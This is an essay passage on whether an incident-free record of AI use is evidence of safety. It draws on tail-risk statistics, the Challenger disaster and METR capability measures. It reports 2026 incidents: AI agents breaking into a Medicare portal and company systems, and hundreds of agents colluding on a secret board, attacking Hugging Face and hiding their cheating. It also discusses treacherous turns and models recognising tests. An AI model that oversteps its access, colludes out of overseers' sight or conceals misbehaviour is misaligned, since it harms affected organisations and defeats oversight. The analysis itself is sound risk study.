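Cirillo and Taleb tested this in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015). They used historians' estimates of deaths in conflicts over the past 2,000 years and split conflicts that lasted more than 25 years into shorter ones. They scaled each death toll to the world population of 2015, so a war that killed one in a thousand of the world's people at the time counts as 7.2 million deaths.

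The fitted α was about 0.53, which would make the average death toll infinite, but no war can kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretched the scale so that the whole world population corresponded to infinity, fitted the tail there and converted the result back. For conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths, the recorded average was 9.1 million and the shadow mean was 31 million. The shadow mean was between 3.3 and 3.8 times the recorded average at all six minimum death tolls they tried. When they instead cut the distribution off at the world population, the estimated mean was about twice the recorded average.

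Cirillo and Taleb repeated the analysis 100,000 times with death tolls drawn at random from between the low and high estimates, and also tried leaving out some conflicts. α hardly changed. These checks deal with errors in the historical data, but much of the shadow mean comes from wars larger than any in living memory. On the fitted curve, about one in 160 conflicts with more than 10,000 deaths would kill over a billion people, and such wars make up roughly three quarters of the shadow mean. They also admit that their curve for the unscaled death tolls fits the largest wars poorly and predicts larger ones than have happened. The shadow mean is good evidence that the recorded average is too low, but the estimate of 31 million is unreliable.

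The argument about the long peace depends on waiting times. Cirillo and Taleb found that wars with at least ten million deaths, without scaling for population, came on average 102 years apart. (Their later reply gives 136.) They treat these wars as arriving at random at a constant rate, which makes the chance of 70 years without one about 50 per cent. The peace up to 2015 was therefore unremarkable. By the usual 5 per cent standard, the peace would have to last about three times the average wait to count as evidence of change, which is the rule of three in reverse. Taleb puts the wait for wars on the scale of the two world wars at 300 years.

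Taleb, in *Additional comments on Cirillo and Taleb(2014)*, calls the apparent drop after 1945 an optical illusion. Anyone who starts counting just after the worst event in a series will probably see a decline. He and Cirillo also quote the historian H. T. Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that war was steadily declining and pointed to nearly 40 years of peace, but the century that followed was the most murderous in history.

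A forum post, *No peace in our time?*, objects that Cirillo and Taleb should have used their own figures scaled for population. A larger population should suffer more large wars even if people are no more violent, and on the scaled figures a war with the equivalent of ten million deaths comes every 37 years. The post says that none has happened since 1945, unless one accepts the highest estimate for the Korean War. The objection is a good one, because scaling lowers the chance of 70 years without such a war from 50 to about 15 per cent. That is still well above the 5 per cent threshold, and the peace would have to last until about 2057 to reach it.

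The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful. If it held, the gaps between large wars, which average 102 years, would differ from that average by a mean of about 75 years, but Cirillo and Taleb report 144. The scaled figures show the same excess. Either large wars cluster or historians have missed many of the older ones, and either way the average gap over 2,000 years is a poor guide to the present.

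Other researchers disagree too. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds a decline in the risk of death in battle in data from 1816 to 2007, but only when it measures the size of wars relative to world population. It cites Aaron Clauset's 2018 analysis of wars between states, which found no evidence of a long peace. Cirillo, in his part of the survey *Forecasting* (2020), says that a few decades of relative peace mean nothing statistically.

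Pinker's reply came before this work and does not address the shadow mean. According to ProSocial World's *Steven Pinker and his critics* (2012), it answered a short early note by Taleb. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker says the attack surprised him because his book already made Taleb's points. The book's chapter on major war opens with 21 pages on how historians read too much into trends, followed by a dozen on the thick-tailed distribution of war sizes. The economist Michael Spagat says much of the book would still hold even if its claim about war proved false, since it also covers other kinds of violence.

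Cirillo and Taleb are right that the peace since 1945 does not establish a decline in the risk of violent conflict, but their data also cannot establish their claim that the risk "has not been decreasing". Suppose the rate of wars with ten million deaths had halved in 1945. The chance of 70 quiet years would then have been 71 per cent instead of 50, a difference far too small to detect from one such period. Supporting either claim requires evidence about the causes of war. Cirillo and Taleb offer some when they point out that, because of nuclear weapons, a single conflict since 1960 could have killed nearly everyone.

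### Where fat tails come from

Language models have caused no catastrophes from which to estimate α, and a record without catastrophes cannot show whether the tails are fat or thin. Fitting a curve to minor incidents would not help much either, because an α estimated from, say, the losses caused by chatbots' false statements would apply to pandemics only if the same process produced both. The argument for premise 1 therefore has to rest on how the losses would arise.

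Exponential growth can turn a thin-tailed variable into a fat-tailed one. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo consider a quantity that grows exponentially, such as deaths in an epidemic. Suppose the total is e^r, where r is the growth rate multiplied by the time it lasts. Suppose also that r follows an exponential distribution, which is thin-tailed, so the probability that r exceeds y is e^(−λy). The total exceeds x whenever r exceeds ln x, which has probability e^(−λ ln x), or x^(−λ). This is a Pareto tail with an α of λ. In their example λ is one half, so r averages 2, and an r of 2 multiplies the starting number by 7. There is a 0.7 per cent chance that r exceeds 10, which multiplies the starting number by more than 22,000.

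The result depends on how r varies. If r follows a bell curve, the total has a lognormal distribution, whose tail is thinner. This distribution can look almost like a bell curve when r varies little and can have a very fat tail when r varies a lot. So showing that a harm multiplies does not establish the value of α, but it does rule out treating the harm as a series of unrelated accidents.

Taleb and colleagues wrote their paper in reply to John Ioannidis. He and his co-authors had estimated that the daily risk of dying of COVID-19, for people under 65 in many badly affected places, was roughly that of a commute by car. Taleb and colleagues replied that car accidents are not contagious, so a sudden excess of a thousand deaths would almost certainly be due to the virus, even if the two risks were equal for one person. They also reported a tail exponent α below 1 for deaths in past pandemics.

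This gives premise 1 some support that doesn't depend on any record of AI use. If a language model helped someone release a contagious pathogen, the number of deaths would depend largely on how the pathogen spread, and past pandemics suggest that the distribution of deaths has a very fat tail, though an engineered pathogen might spread differently from natural ones. If a model's error helped start a war, the data on wars would be relevant. But data on the size of pandemics and wars don't show how likely a model is to cause one, so a defender can accept premise 1 and still argue that the probability is negligible.

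Correlation can also turn small losses into very large ones. Suppose a million people use a model, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of being harmed in a given month. If the harms are independent, about 1,000 people are harmed each month, and the number rarely falls outside 900 to 1,100. If a shared flaw harms either everyone or no one, the monthly average is still 1,000, but on average 999 months in 1,000 pass without harm and all million people are harmed in the other. Unlike a loss that follows a Pareto distribution, the monthly total has a maximum, but nobody could estimate it from a few years of months without harm.

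Taleb also argues for fat tails from uncertainty about the estimates, not from how losses arise. Describing losses with a bell curve requires estimating its standard deviation. That estimate has an error, and so does the estimate of the error. With five such layers of 10 per cent each, an event ten standard deviations from the average becomes about a trillion times more probable. (The headings of the book's two tables for this calculation seem to be swapped.) But this requires the errors to stay large at every layer. If they start at 20 per cent and each is a tenth smaller than the last, the variance, the square of the standard deviation, rises by less than 30 per cent however many layers there are. Because the argument applies equally to estimates of body weight, it cannot show that AI losses in particular are fat-tailed, but it is a good reason to distrust tiny calculated probabilities.

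### If the losses are not fat-tailed

An ordinary record of losses is much more useful where premise 1 is false. For example, if the harm from bad chatbot advice has an α of 3 or more, a thousand recorded cases would reveal nearly all of the average loss, although the record could still be out of date or omit the harm.

Ruling out a Pareto tail is not enough to defend the clean record, however. The losing strategy at the start had only two possible outcomes, a gain of $1 and a loss of $1,000, and its clean years were still misleading. The critic's argument only requires a possible loss so large that it would matter even at the low frequencies compatible with the record.

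Suppose the only possible catastrophe would kill exactly ten million people. After four clean years, the rate could still be as high as 0.75 catastrophes a year, or 7.5 million expected deaths a year. Hardly anyone believes the risk is that high, but their reasons come from outside the record. Lowering the bound to 1,000 expected deaths a year from the record alone would require showing that the catastrophe happens less than once in 10,000 years, which would take 30,000 clean years at steady use.

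A defender can do better by establishing a limit on the loss. Suppose the only harm a company's chatbot can do is to issue refunds of up to $100 that customers are not owed. After a million conversations without a wrongful refund, the rule of three puts the chance of one below three in a million, and so the average loss below $0.0003 a conversation. But if a customer publishes a trick that works every time, the next million conversations could cost $100 million. A $10,000 limit on total daily refunds would prevent that, and the company could rely on it from the first day, without any record.

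## Checking whether the record could have shown the harm

The rule of three treats an exposure as harmless if nobody has reported harm from it. This is doubtful under Premise 3, because harm can occur without anyone reporting it. Suppose each exposure causes harm with probability p, and each harmful event has probability d of having been recorded by now. Each exposure then has probability p × d of causing a recorded harm. After n exposures and no reports, the upper bound on p × d is about 3/n, so the bound on p is about 3/(n × d). If people discover only one harmful event in ten, the bound after 1,000 exposures without a report is 3 per cent rather than 0.3 per cent, the same as after 100 exposures with complete reporting.

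For a catastrophe that kills millions of people, d is close to 1, but investigators might never learn that a language model had helped cause it. The causes, such as the misalignment that Breakthrough Journal does not find in released models, are much easier to miss than the catastrophe itself.

### Months between an incident and its disclosure

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files. (An agent is a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser.) According to the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had noted the incident internally by 12 August, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. On 10 September the company emailed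 Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Nobody there noticed the email for almost 36 hours, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September, more than three months after it happened. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, he said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed anyone's personal details. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI attributed its delay in notifying the government to "validating and investigating the facts".

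Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three companies in May, during cybersecurity tests by a firm called Irregular. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* says Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the breaches on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal reported them.

Two other cases came out sooner. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, July 2026) covers breaches in tests that dated back to April. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026) covers a July attack by a large group of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible.

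| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude models enter three organisations | From April | By late July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | Late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI agent enters Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 23 September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), late July (OpenAI's part in it) |

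A news search on 15 July would have found none of these four incidents, although all four had already happened. The same search on 1 September would have found the Claude and Hugging Face incidents, but not the other two, which Google and OpenAI already knew about.

A fixed reporting delay has only a limited effect on a long record. Suppose every incident becomes public after exactly four months. The last four months of use then provide no evidence of safety. If use is steady, those months make up 8 per cent of a four-year record. If use doubles every year, they contain about 21 per cent of all use so far, and leaving them out raises the bound by about a quarter.

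Incidents that never become public are a bigger problem. Services Australia learned of the Medicare breach from OpenAI, which found it only because it reviewed past evaluation and training runs for misaligned behaviour. That review could not have found a similar breach by a customer's agent. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the Gemini breaches because its safety checks had worked as intended. If companies publish only what they consider failures, the public record omits incidents in which they think their safety checks worked. We therefore don't know d for such incidents, and we cannot estimate it from the ones that became public.

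### When nobody survives to keep the record

Some events would leave no one to record them. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argue that this makes history look safer than it was. They imagine a supervolcano with a 50 per cent chance of erupting in a given period and a 10 per cent chance that humanity survives an eruption. Out of 1,000 such planets, 500 have no eruption. The other 500 have one, and people survive on 50 of them. People are therefore alive on 550 planets, and only 50 of those, one in 11, have an eruption in their past. The true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the frequency found in the survivors' histories.

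This ratio grows without limit as the chance of survival approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity. We could never find traces of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit the Earth in the last million years, for example, because such an impact would have prevented us from existing. They call the region of unobservable events the anthropic shadow. They suggest using evidence that doesn't depend on our survival instead, such as a count of asteroids now near the Earth.

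Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, had already applied similar reasoning to fears that a particle collider might destroy the planet. Some physicists were reassured that the Earth had survived natural events for billions of years. Tegmark and Bostrom replied that any observer would find that their own planet had survived, however common such disasters were, so they used the date of the Earth's formation instead. If disasters that sterilise whole regions of space were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed about nine billion years after the Big Bang, which would be unlikely if such disasters typically happened more than once every 2.5 billion years.

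Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that the shadow should not change how we estimate risks, mainly because survival is itself evidence of a low rate. Suppose that besides the 1,000 dangerous planets there are 1,000 safer ones, each with only a 1 per cent chance of an eruption. People survive on 991 of the safer planets, and 990 of those have never had an eruption.

| | Dangerous planets | Safer planets |
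|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People survive | 550 | 991 |
| People survive and find no eruption | 500 | 990 |

If we take survival for granted, finding no eruption is weak evidence of safety, because 91 per cent of surviving populations on dangerous planets find none, compared with 99.9 per cent on safer planets. But survival is nearly twice as common on the safer planets. Given both facts, the odds are about two to one that an observer who finds no eruption is on a safer planet. A Martian watching one of these planets through a telescope, whose own survival was never in doubt, would calculate the same odds.

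Thomas says that the 5.5-fold error describes how few past eruptions a survivor should expect to find when the true chance of an eruption is already known. Someone who instead wants to estimate that chance from the number of past eruptions must also count their own survival as evidence, and the two effects cancel. He compares this with a study of centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet. Their survival is no evidence about the diet if the researcher looked for people aged 100, but it is good evidence for the diet if the researcher chose them at random when they were young and they all reached 100.

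The table of planets assumes that we can treat ourselves as a random survivor from many worlds, which some philosophers reject. Thomas's own argument avoids this assumption. An Earthling and a Martian can know all the same facts about the Earth's history, and he sees no reason why knowing whether one is the Earthling or the Martian should change the estimate. He accepts that the underlying principles are contentious. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* rejects a Cold War version of the argument, that the absence of a nuclear war proves nothing because the dead could not have noticed one.

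A thought experiment about decisions also favours the critics. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and another fires once in 1,000. Someone picks one at random, survives a shot at their own head and has to play again. Players who keep the same gun survive both rounds about half the time, while players who switch survive both about one time in 1,000. If survival were no evidence about which gun they had picked, keeping it and switching would be equally good.

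The dispute matters less for language models than it might seem. A catastrophe that killed ten million people would leave more than 99 per cent of the world's population to record it, so the anthropic shadow could hardly distort the record even if Ćirković and colleagues are right. The shadow could matter for extinction, but a defender gains very little there even if the critics are right. Surviving four years with chatbots would then be evidence about extinction, but by the bound for four clean years it would exclude only an annual chance above 53 per cent.

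### Near misses read as successes

A near miss has the same causes as a catastrophe but doesn't produce the same losses. An observer who counts only catastrophes will record it as another success. NASA did this with the Space Shuttle, which flew 24 times without losing a crew before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

The 24 flights were weak evidence on their own. By the exact form of the rule of three, they ruled out only loss rates above about 12 per cent. Engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly one in 100 per flight, and managers put it at one in 100,000. A run of 24 safe flights had a 79 per cent chance of happening under the engineers' estimate and was almost certain under the managers', so it could hardly settle which estimate was right.

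The flights had produced other evidence, however. On several of them, hot gas had eroded or leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the solid rocket boosters. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the official accident report, describes how officials took the success of those flights as evidence that the damage was acceptable. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in an experiment, and officials called this a safety factor of three.

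Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, thought this misused the term "safety factor". If an engineer designs a bridge to carry a certain load and a beam cracks a third of the way through under that load, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all. The booster designers had not expected any erosion either. Since nobody understood what caused the erosion or why it varied between flights, nobody could say that it would stop a third of the way through next time.

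Feynman also explained why a short record can contain useful information about rare disasters. If the chance of failure were one in 100,000, engineers would see a long string of perfect flights and could not measure the chance. If it were much higher, they would see problems and near failures well before a disaster, as NASA had. Solid-fuel rockets in general had also failed far more often than once in 100,000 flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, and Feynman thought special care might reduce the rate to a little under one in 100, though probably not to one in 1,000.

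NASA kept failures of the Shuttle's main engines off the record by changing what counted as a failure. Some turbine blades had cracked. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates civil aircraft, treats a cracked blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only blades that broke completely. By that definition, no engine had failed. Feynman accepted that cracks might always grow slowly enough for inspectors to catch them, but he doubted that anyone knew this.

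The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found, in the chapter of its report titled *An Accident Rooted in History*, that NASA and its contractor first failed to recognise the problem with the joint, then failed to fix it, and finally treated it as an acceptable risk. According to another chapter, *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, the people who decided to launch did not know about the recent O-ring damage. The joint's record therefore looked better to them than to the engineers, much as the record of AI incidents looked better to the public than to developers in the summer of 2026.

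The Shuttle flew 135 times before it retired in 2011, and two of those flights killed their crews, or one in 67.5. If the true chance of losing a crew was one in 100 on every flight, the probability of two or more losses was about 39 per cent. If it was one in 100,000, as managers had estimated, the probability was about one in a million. The chance probably changed over 30 years of flights, but no plausible change would make the managers' estimate credible.

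### Good behaviour that depends on being watched

Unlike the O-rings, a sufficiently capable AI system might behave differently when it is being inspected. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system whose goals conflict with its makers' cooperates while it is weak, because they would otherwise correct it or switch it off, and acts on its own goals only once nobody can stop it. Until then its record would look like that of a system that shares its makers' goals, so each new day of good behavior would fit both explanations, as with Taleb's turkey.

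The theory of a treacherous turn would be impossible to test against behaviour if concealment were always perfect. But models of moderate ability should try concealment too early or do it badly, and people would then catch some of them. A long record with no failed attempts would be some evidence against a treacherous turn, provided that people had looked for them.

To conceal its behaviour during tests, a model must also be able to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of humans scored 0.92. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work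 than on ordinary chats. Today's models are much more capable and may well do better.

Such a score doesn't determine how much evidence of safety a clean test record provides. Suppose a model would misbehave only when it classified a situation as real use, and researchers gave it 100 tests in which it could misbehave. If it misclassified one test in 20 as real use, the probability that it would misbehave at least once would be 99.4 per cent. If it misbehaved only when it was almost certain, and so misclassified only one test in 10,000, the probability would be 1 per cent. Two models with the same ability to recognise tests could therefore leave very different records if they required different levels of certainty before misbehaving. A model that can recognise tests may also behave no differently in them.

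Evaluation awareness can also make a test record look worse than real use. According to Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026), Google says that Gemini treated the three companies' websites as part of its test. A model may take actions in an apparent exercise that it would refuse to take against a real company. This partly supports discounting incidents from tests, but a model that mistakes real companies for part of an exercise can still harm them.

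### The Hugging Face attack as a near miss

The attack on Hugging Face began in a test of how well OpenAI's models could hack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored, which METR thought a better explanation than an attempt to steal the answers.

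Breakthrough Journal accepts that the agents communicated in secret, violated instructions and covered up their cheating. It attributes this to how OpenAI trained and tested them. Training had rewarded undetected cheating, so the agents learned to cheat and hide it. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and almost unlimited computing budgets in a poorly secured test environment, and deliberately switched off the safeguards used in its commercial products. The essay finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition.

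*AI's risks are no reason for panic*, a Bloomberg editorial reprinted in The Korea Times in October 2026, takes a similar view. It argues that the incidents so far call for prudence more than panic. It says that follow-up analyses traced the recent incidents to flaws in oversight and engineering more than to mysterious new capabilities, and that companies can reduce such flaws with established practices such as secure test environments and continuous monitoring.

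These accounts mostly agree about what happened, and the engineering explanation is probably right, but the incidents may still be evidence of danger. The joint on the Challenger booster was also an engineering flaw that established practice could have fixed. A flaw remains a warning until someone has understood and removed it, or has shown that it cannot occur where it would do serious damage.

Breakthrough Journal attributes some of the causes to the test and one to the agents. Customers do not normally use models with the safeguards off, and few could pay for 1,200 agents with almost unlimited budgets. But a habit of cheating and hiding it, once learned in training, would remain in a released model. The essay says that agents apply what they have learned in new situations. If so, the good record of released models may be due to their safeguards and easier tasks, and it would be a poor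 guide to what happens if those safeguards fail.

Whether the incidents involved released products depends on what counts as one.

| Incident | Setting | Relation to released products |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's cybersecurity test | Commercial safeguards switched off |
| Medicare | OpenAI's internal evaluation | Internal agent without the usual public safeguards |
| Gemini | Irregular's cybersecurity test | A model from a public product line |
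| Claude | Misconfigured cybersecurity tests | Opus 4.7, from a public product line, as well as Mythos 5 and an internal model |

None of these incidents happened during a customer's ordinary use of a product. But Breakthrough Journal goes too far in saying that every prominent incident involved models in training. Anthropic's tests included a named model from a line it sells, though some of the tests may have come before that model's release. People have also used AI to hack, and The Korea Times says these episodes involved faster or more sophisticated use of familiar methods.

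Google defends Gemini by pointing out that the model stopped by itself in all three cases, which raises the same question as the O-rings. This is better evidence than a partly eroded ring, because Google trains its models to behave responsibly, whereas nobody designed the rings to erode by a third. But it is reassuring only if we know why the model stopped and whether it would stop again. ETV Bharat reports that in similar tests, Claude carried on after realising that it was dealing with real companies.

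The number of incidents also depends on what we count. Irregular says that the breaches in its tests, which affected OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, all had the same underlying problem. If we are counting failures of test security, they are closer to one event than to four. But they are also evidence about the models. Systems from several developers did similar things when the same mistake gave them the opportunity, so the behaviour is probably not peculiar to one company's training.

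The choice of exposure affects the rate even more. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs, and the known incidents among them are few. ITPro mentions six further cases of misaligned behaviour that the company disclosed shortly before the Medicare announcement, but even with dozens more, the rate would be tiny. In the Hugging Face test, 700 of the 1,200 agents, or 58 per cent, joined the attack. That figure also exaggerates the risk, because the agents influenced each other and so amount to far fewer than 1,200 independent trials.

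Most of the billions of runs, such as requests for recipes, presumably do not count as exposures. A defender of released models would do better to count only the runs in which an agent had both a reason and an opportunity to break into something, the commercial safeguards were on, and someone was checking what the agent did.

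## Checking whether the record applies to newer systems

Even a complete record describes only the systems that produced it. Using it to predict how the next system will behave requires assuming stationarity, meaning that the process that produced the record will also produce future events. The rule of three depends on this assumption because it gives every exposure the same probability p. According to Premise 4, the assumption fails for language models. Developers replace their models within months. For example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Opus 5.5 in September.

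An old record understates a new model's safety if developers have trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests, and overstates it if the model can do harm that the old one couldn't. Suppose that use and the risk per conversation both double every year. The expected number of catastrophes then quadruples every year, so if the first year carries 1 unit of risk, the fifth carries 256, compared with 85 for the first four years combined. After four years without a catastrophe, the upper bound for the fifth is nine catastrophes, compared with 3.2 if only use doubles. Nobody knows whether the risk per conversation is rising, and a record without catastrophes can't be used to find out.

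### From minutes to hours

METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face attack, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines length as the time a task takes a human expert, so a model with a 50% time horizon of one hour should succeed half the time at tasks that take an expert one hour. METR bases its estimates on more than a hundred software tasks. It estimated a horizon of 3.5 minutes for one model and at least 16 hours for another, and Lee (2026) lists several of the models between those two in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

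| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (the original ChatGPT) | November 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | about 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (evaluation) | at least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, which means it doubled every four and a half months.

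The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could show its limits. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered the time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

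Critics also doubt that the tasks resemble real work. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a computer can score all of them, that none involves interacting with other agents and that very few penalise mistakes. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that a 50 per cent success rate is a low bar and doesn't measure reliability. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites internal data from OpenAI and Google showing that models manage much shorter tasks in actual research than the benchmark suggests. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work also grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

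These are good reasons not to read 16 hours as two days of ordinary office work, but they give little reason to assume stationarity. If the true horizon of Mythos Preview were a tenth of METR's figure, it would still be 27 times that of GPT-4. How much reliability matters depends on the harm. Someone who can retry a failed attack without penalty has a 97 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, if each has a 50 per cent chance. But a plan with ten steps, each with a 50 per cent chance and no second attempt, works about once in 1,000 times.

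As models become more capable, less of the record counts as exposure, because earlier models may have been too weak to cause the harm. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to do eight hours of skilled work unaided. If we ignore occasional lucky successes by weaker models, Opus 4.6 is the first model in the table that could have caused it. Only about nine months of the four years without a catastrophe then count, and if use was steady, the upper bound rises from 0.75 to 4 catastrophes a year. If the catastrophe requires 100 hours of work, the record may contain no exposure.

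People also use models differently now. The original ChatGPT returned text, which affected the world only if a person acted on it. Agents can act on their own, as the Medicare breach showed. A trillion chats can show whether a model gives bad advice, but they provide little evidence about what it does with a network connection.

The pace of change may be rising. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a report METR published on 5 November after 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true factor could be from 1.3 to 3. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful.

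Zvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's estimate of the acceleration rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 when it included models that Anthropic has not released. The public record therefore describes weaker systems than those Anthropic already runs internally.

### GPT-2 and its successors

GPT-2 is an early case with a known outcome. OpenAI announced the model, which could continue a passage in plausible prose, in February 2019. The company withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others online and automate spam and phishing. It released a version with 124 million weights immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. When Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the text, the May, August and November versions scored 6.07, 6.72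 and 6.91 out of 10, so doubling the model's size in the last step raised credibility only slightly.

With the final release, OpenAI said it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat, and that it expected misuse to become more likely as generated text became more reliable and coherent.

The warnings about GPT-2 concerned propaganda and fraud, not catastrophe, and later misuse partly confirmed them, though people have since cited the episode as a false alarm about a model that now looks primitive. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that used its newer models to write posts and comments, but it found no sign that using the models had significantly increased the operations' audiences. It was therefore wrong to conclude from GPT-2's nine months without observed misuse that propagandists would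 not use language models. On OpenAI's evidence, though, a prediction that such propaganda would do little damage still held more than four years later.

### Crying wolf

At a New York Times conference in 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem", because systems "keep being released and keep not ending the world". Sarah Guo, a venture capitalist on the same panel, said people had once expected everything from trains to electricity to end the world.

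Guo's comparison is weak. Victorian doctors worried that train journeys would drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers in 1889 feared overhead wires after one killed a lineman in public view, but these were fears of local harm. The millennium bug, another common comparison, was a real fault that programmers spent more than a decade repairing. The quiet New Year of 2000 shows that computers worked after the repairs, but it is little evidence of what would have happened without them. Similarly, if a company achieves a clean record under strict precautions and then relaxes them because nothing has gone wrong, the record no longer applies, because the process that produced it has changed.

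Roose's charge would be stronger if the best-known warnings had predicted a catastrophe that failed to arrive. The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. That May, many researchers signed a statement that called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority. Neither document gave a date or said that existing models were about to cause a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted in 2023 that AI would surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, or between 2028 and 2043.

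Some advocates set their thresholds too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy non-profit, proposed strict rules for models trained with as few as 10^23 arithmetic operations, a level that at least one freely downloadable model had already passed. Proposing regulation is different from predicting disaster, but someone who has watched models pass one threshold harmlessly has some reason to trust the next one less. Warnings without dates cannot be proved wrong, but they also give no reason to expect a catastrophe from the next model rather than from the twentieth.

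### Safe steps towards an unknown threshold

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes about AI, defends repeated warnings with an example in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. A patient wants to try an experimental drug, and the doctor warns that 100 milligrams may not be safe. The doctor repeats the warning at 250 and 500 milligrams, and the patient takes each dose without harm. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Alexander argues that a warning that a dose may be harmful is not proved wrong when that dose turns out to be harmless.

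Alexander applies this to SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. (He gives the threshold as 10^25.) Critics said people had already worried needlessly about models trained with 10^23 and 10^24 operations. Alexander replies that AI will surely be able to hack important systems or help terrorists at some level, so the only question is where that level lies.

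His numerical example concerns the war in Ukraine. One theory gives each new type of Western weapon a 2 per cent chance of provoking a Russian nuclear strike, and a rival theory gives it no chance. If the two theories start at even odds, three deliveries without a strike lower the first theory's probability only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. The example assumes that the risk is the same at every step. With increasing drug doses, the risk rises at each step, so the safe steps are even weaker evidence about the next one.

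Alexander limits the argument to dangers that grow. The chance that the winners of an American election will abolish democracy does not rise with each election until it becomes a certainty, so a forecaster who repeatedly gives it a high probability and is wrong should lose credibility. A critic of AI therefore needs separate reasons to think that the danger increases with each new model. Growing capability is one such reason, though defences may also improve.

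A reader of Astral Codex Ten asked how many harmless doses should persuade the doctor that the drug is safe. Another reader replied with an example in which you are 99 per cent sure that something will happen within 1,000 days and think each day equally likely. After 500 days without it, you should still be 98 per cent sure, and you should reach even odds only after about 990. The doctor can do the same calculation with doses, but has to decide in advance how likely each dose is to be the lethal one. For AI, it isn't even clear whether to count years, computation or some measure of skill.

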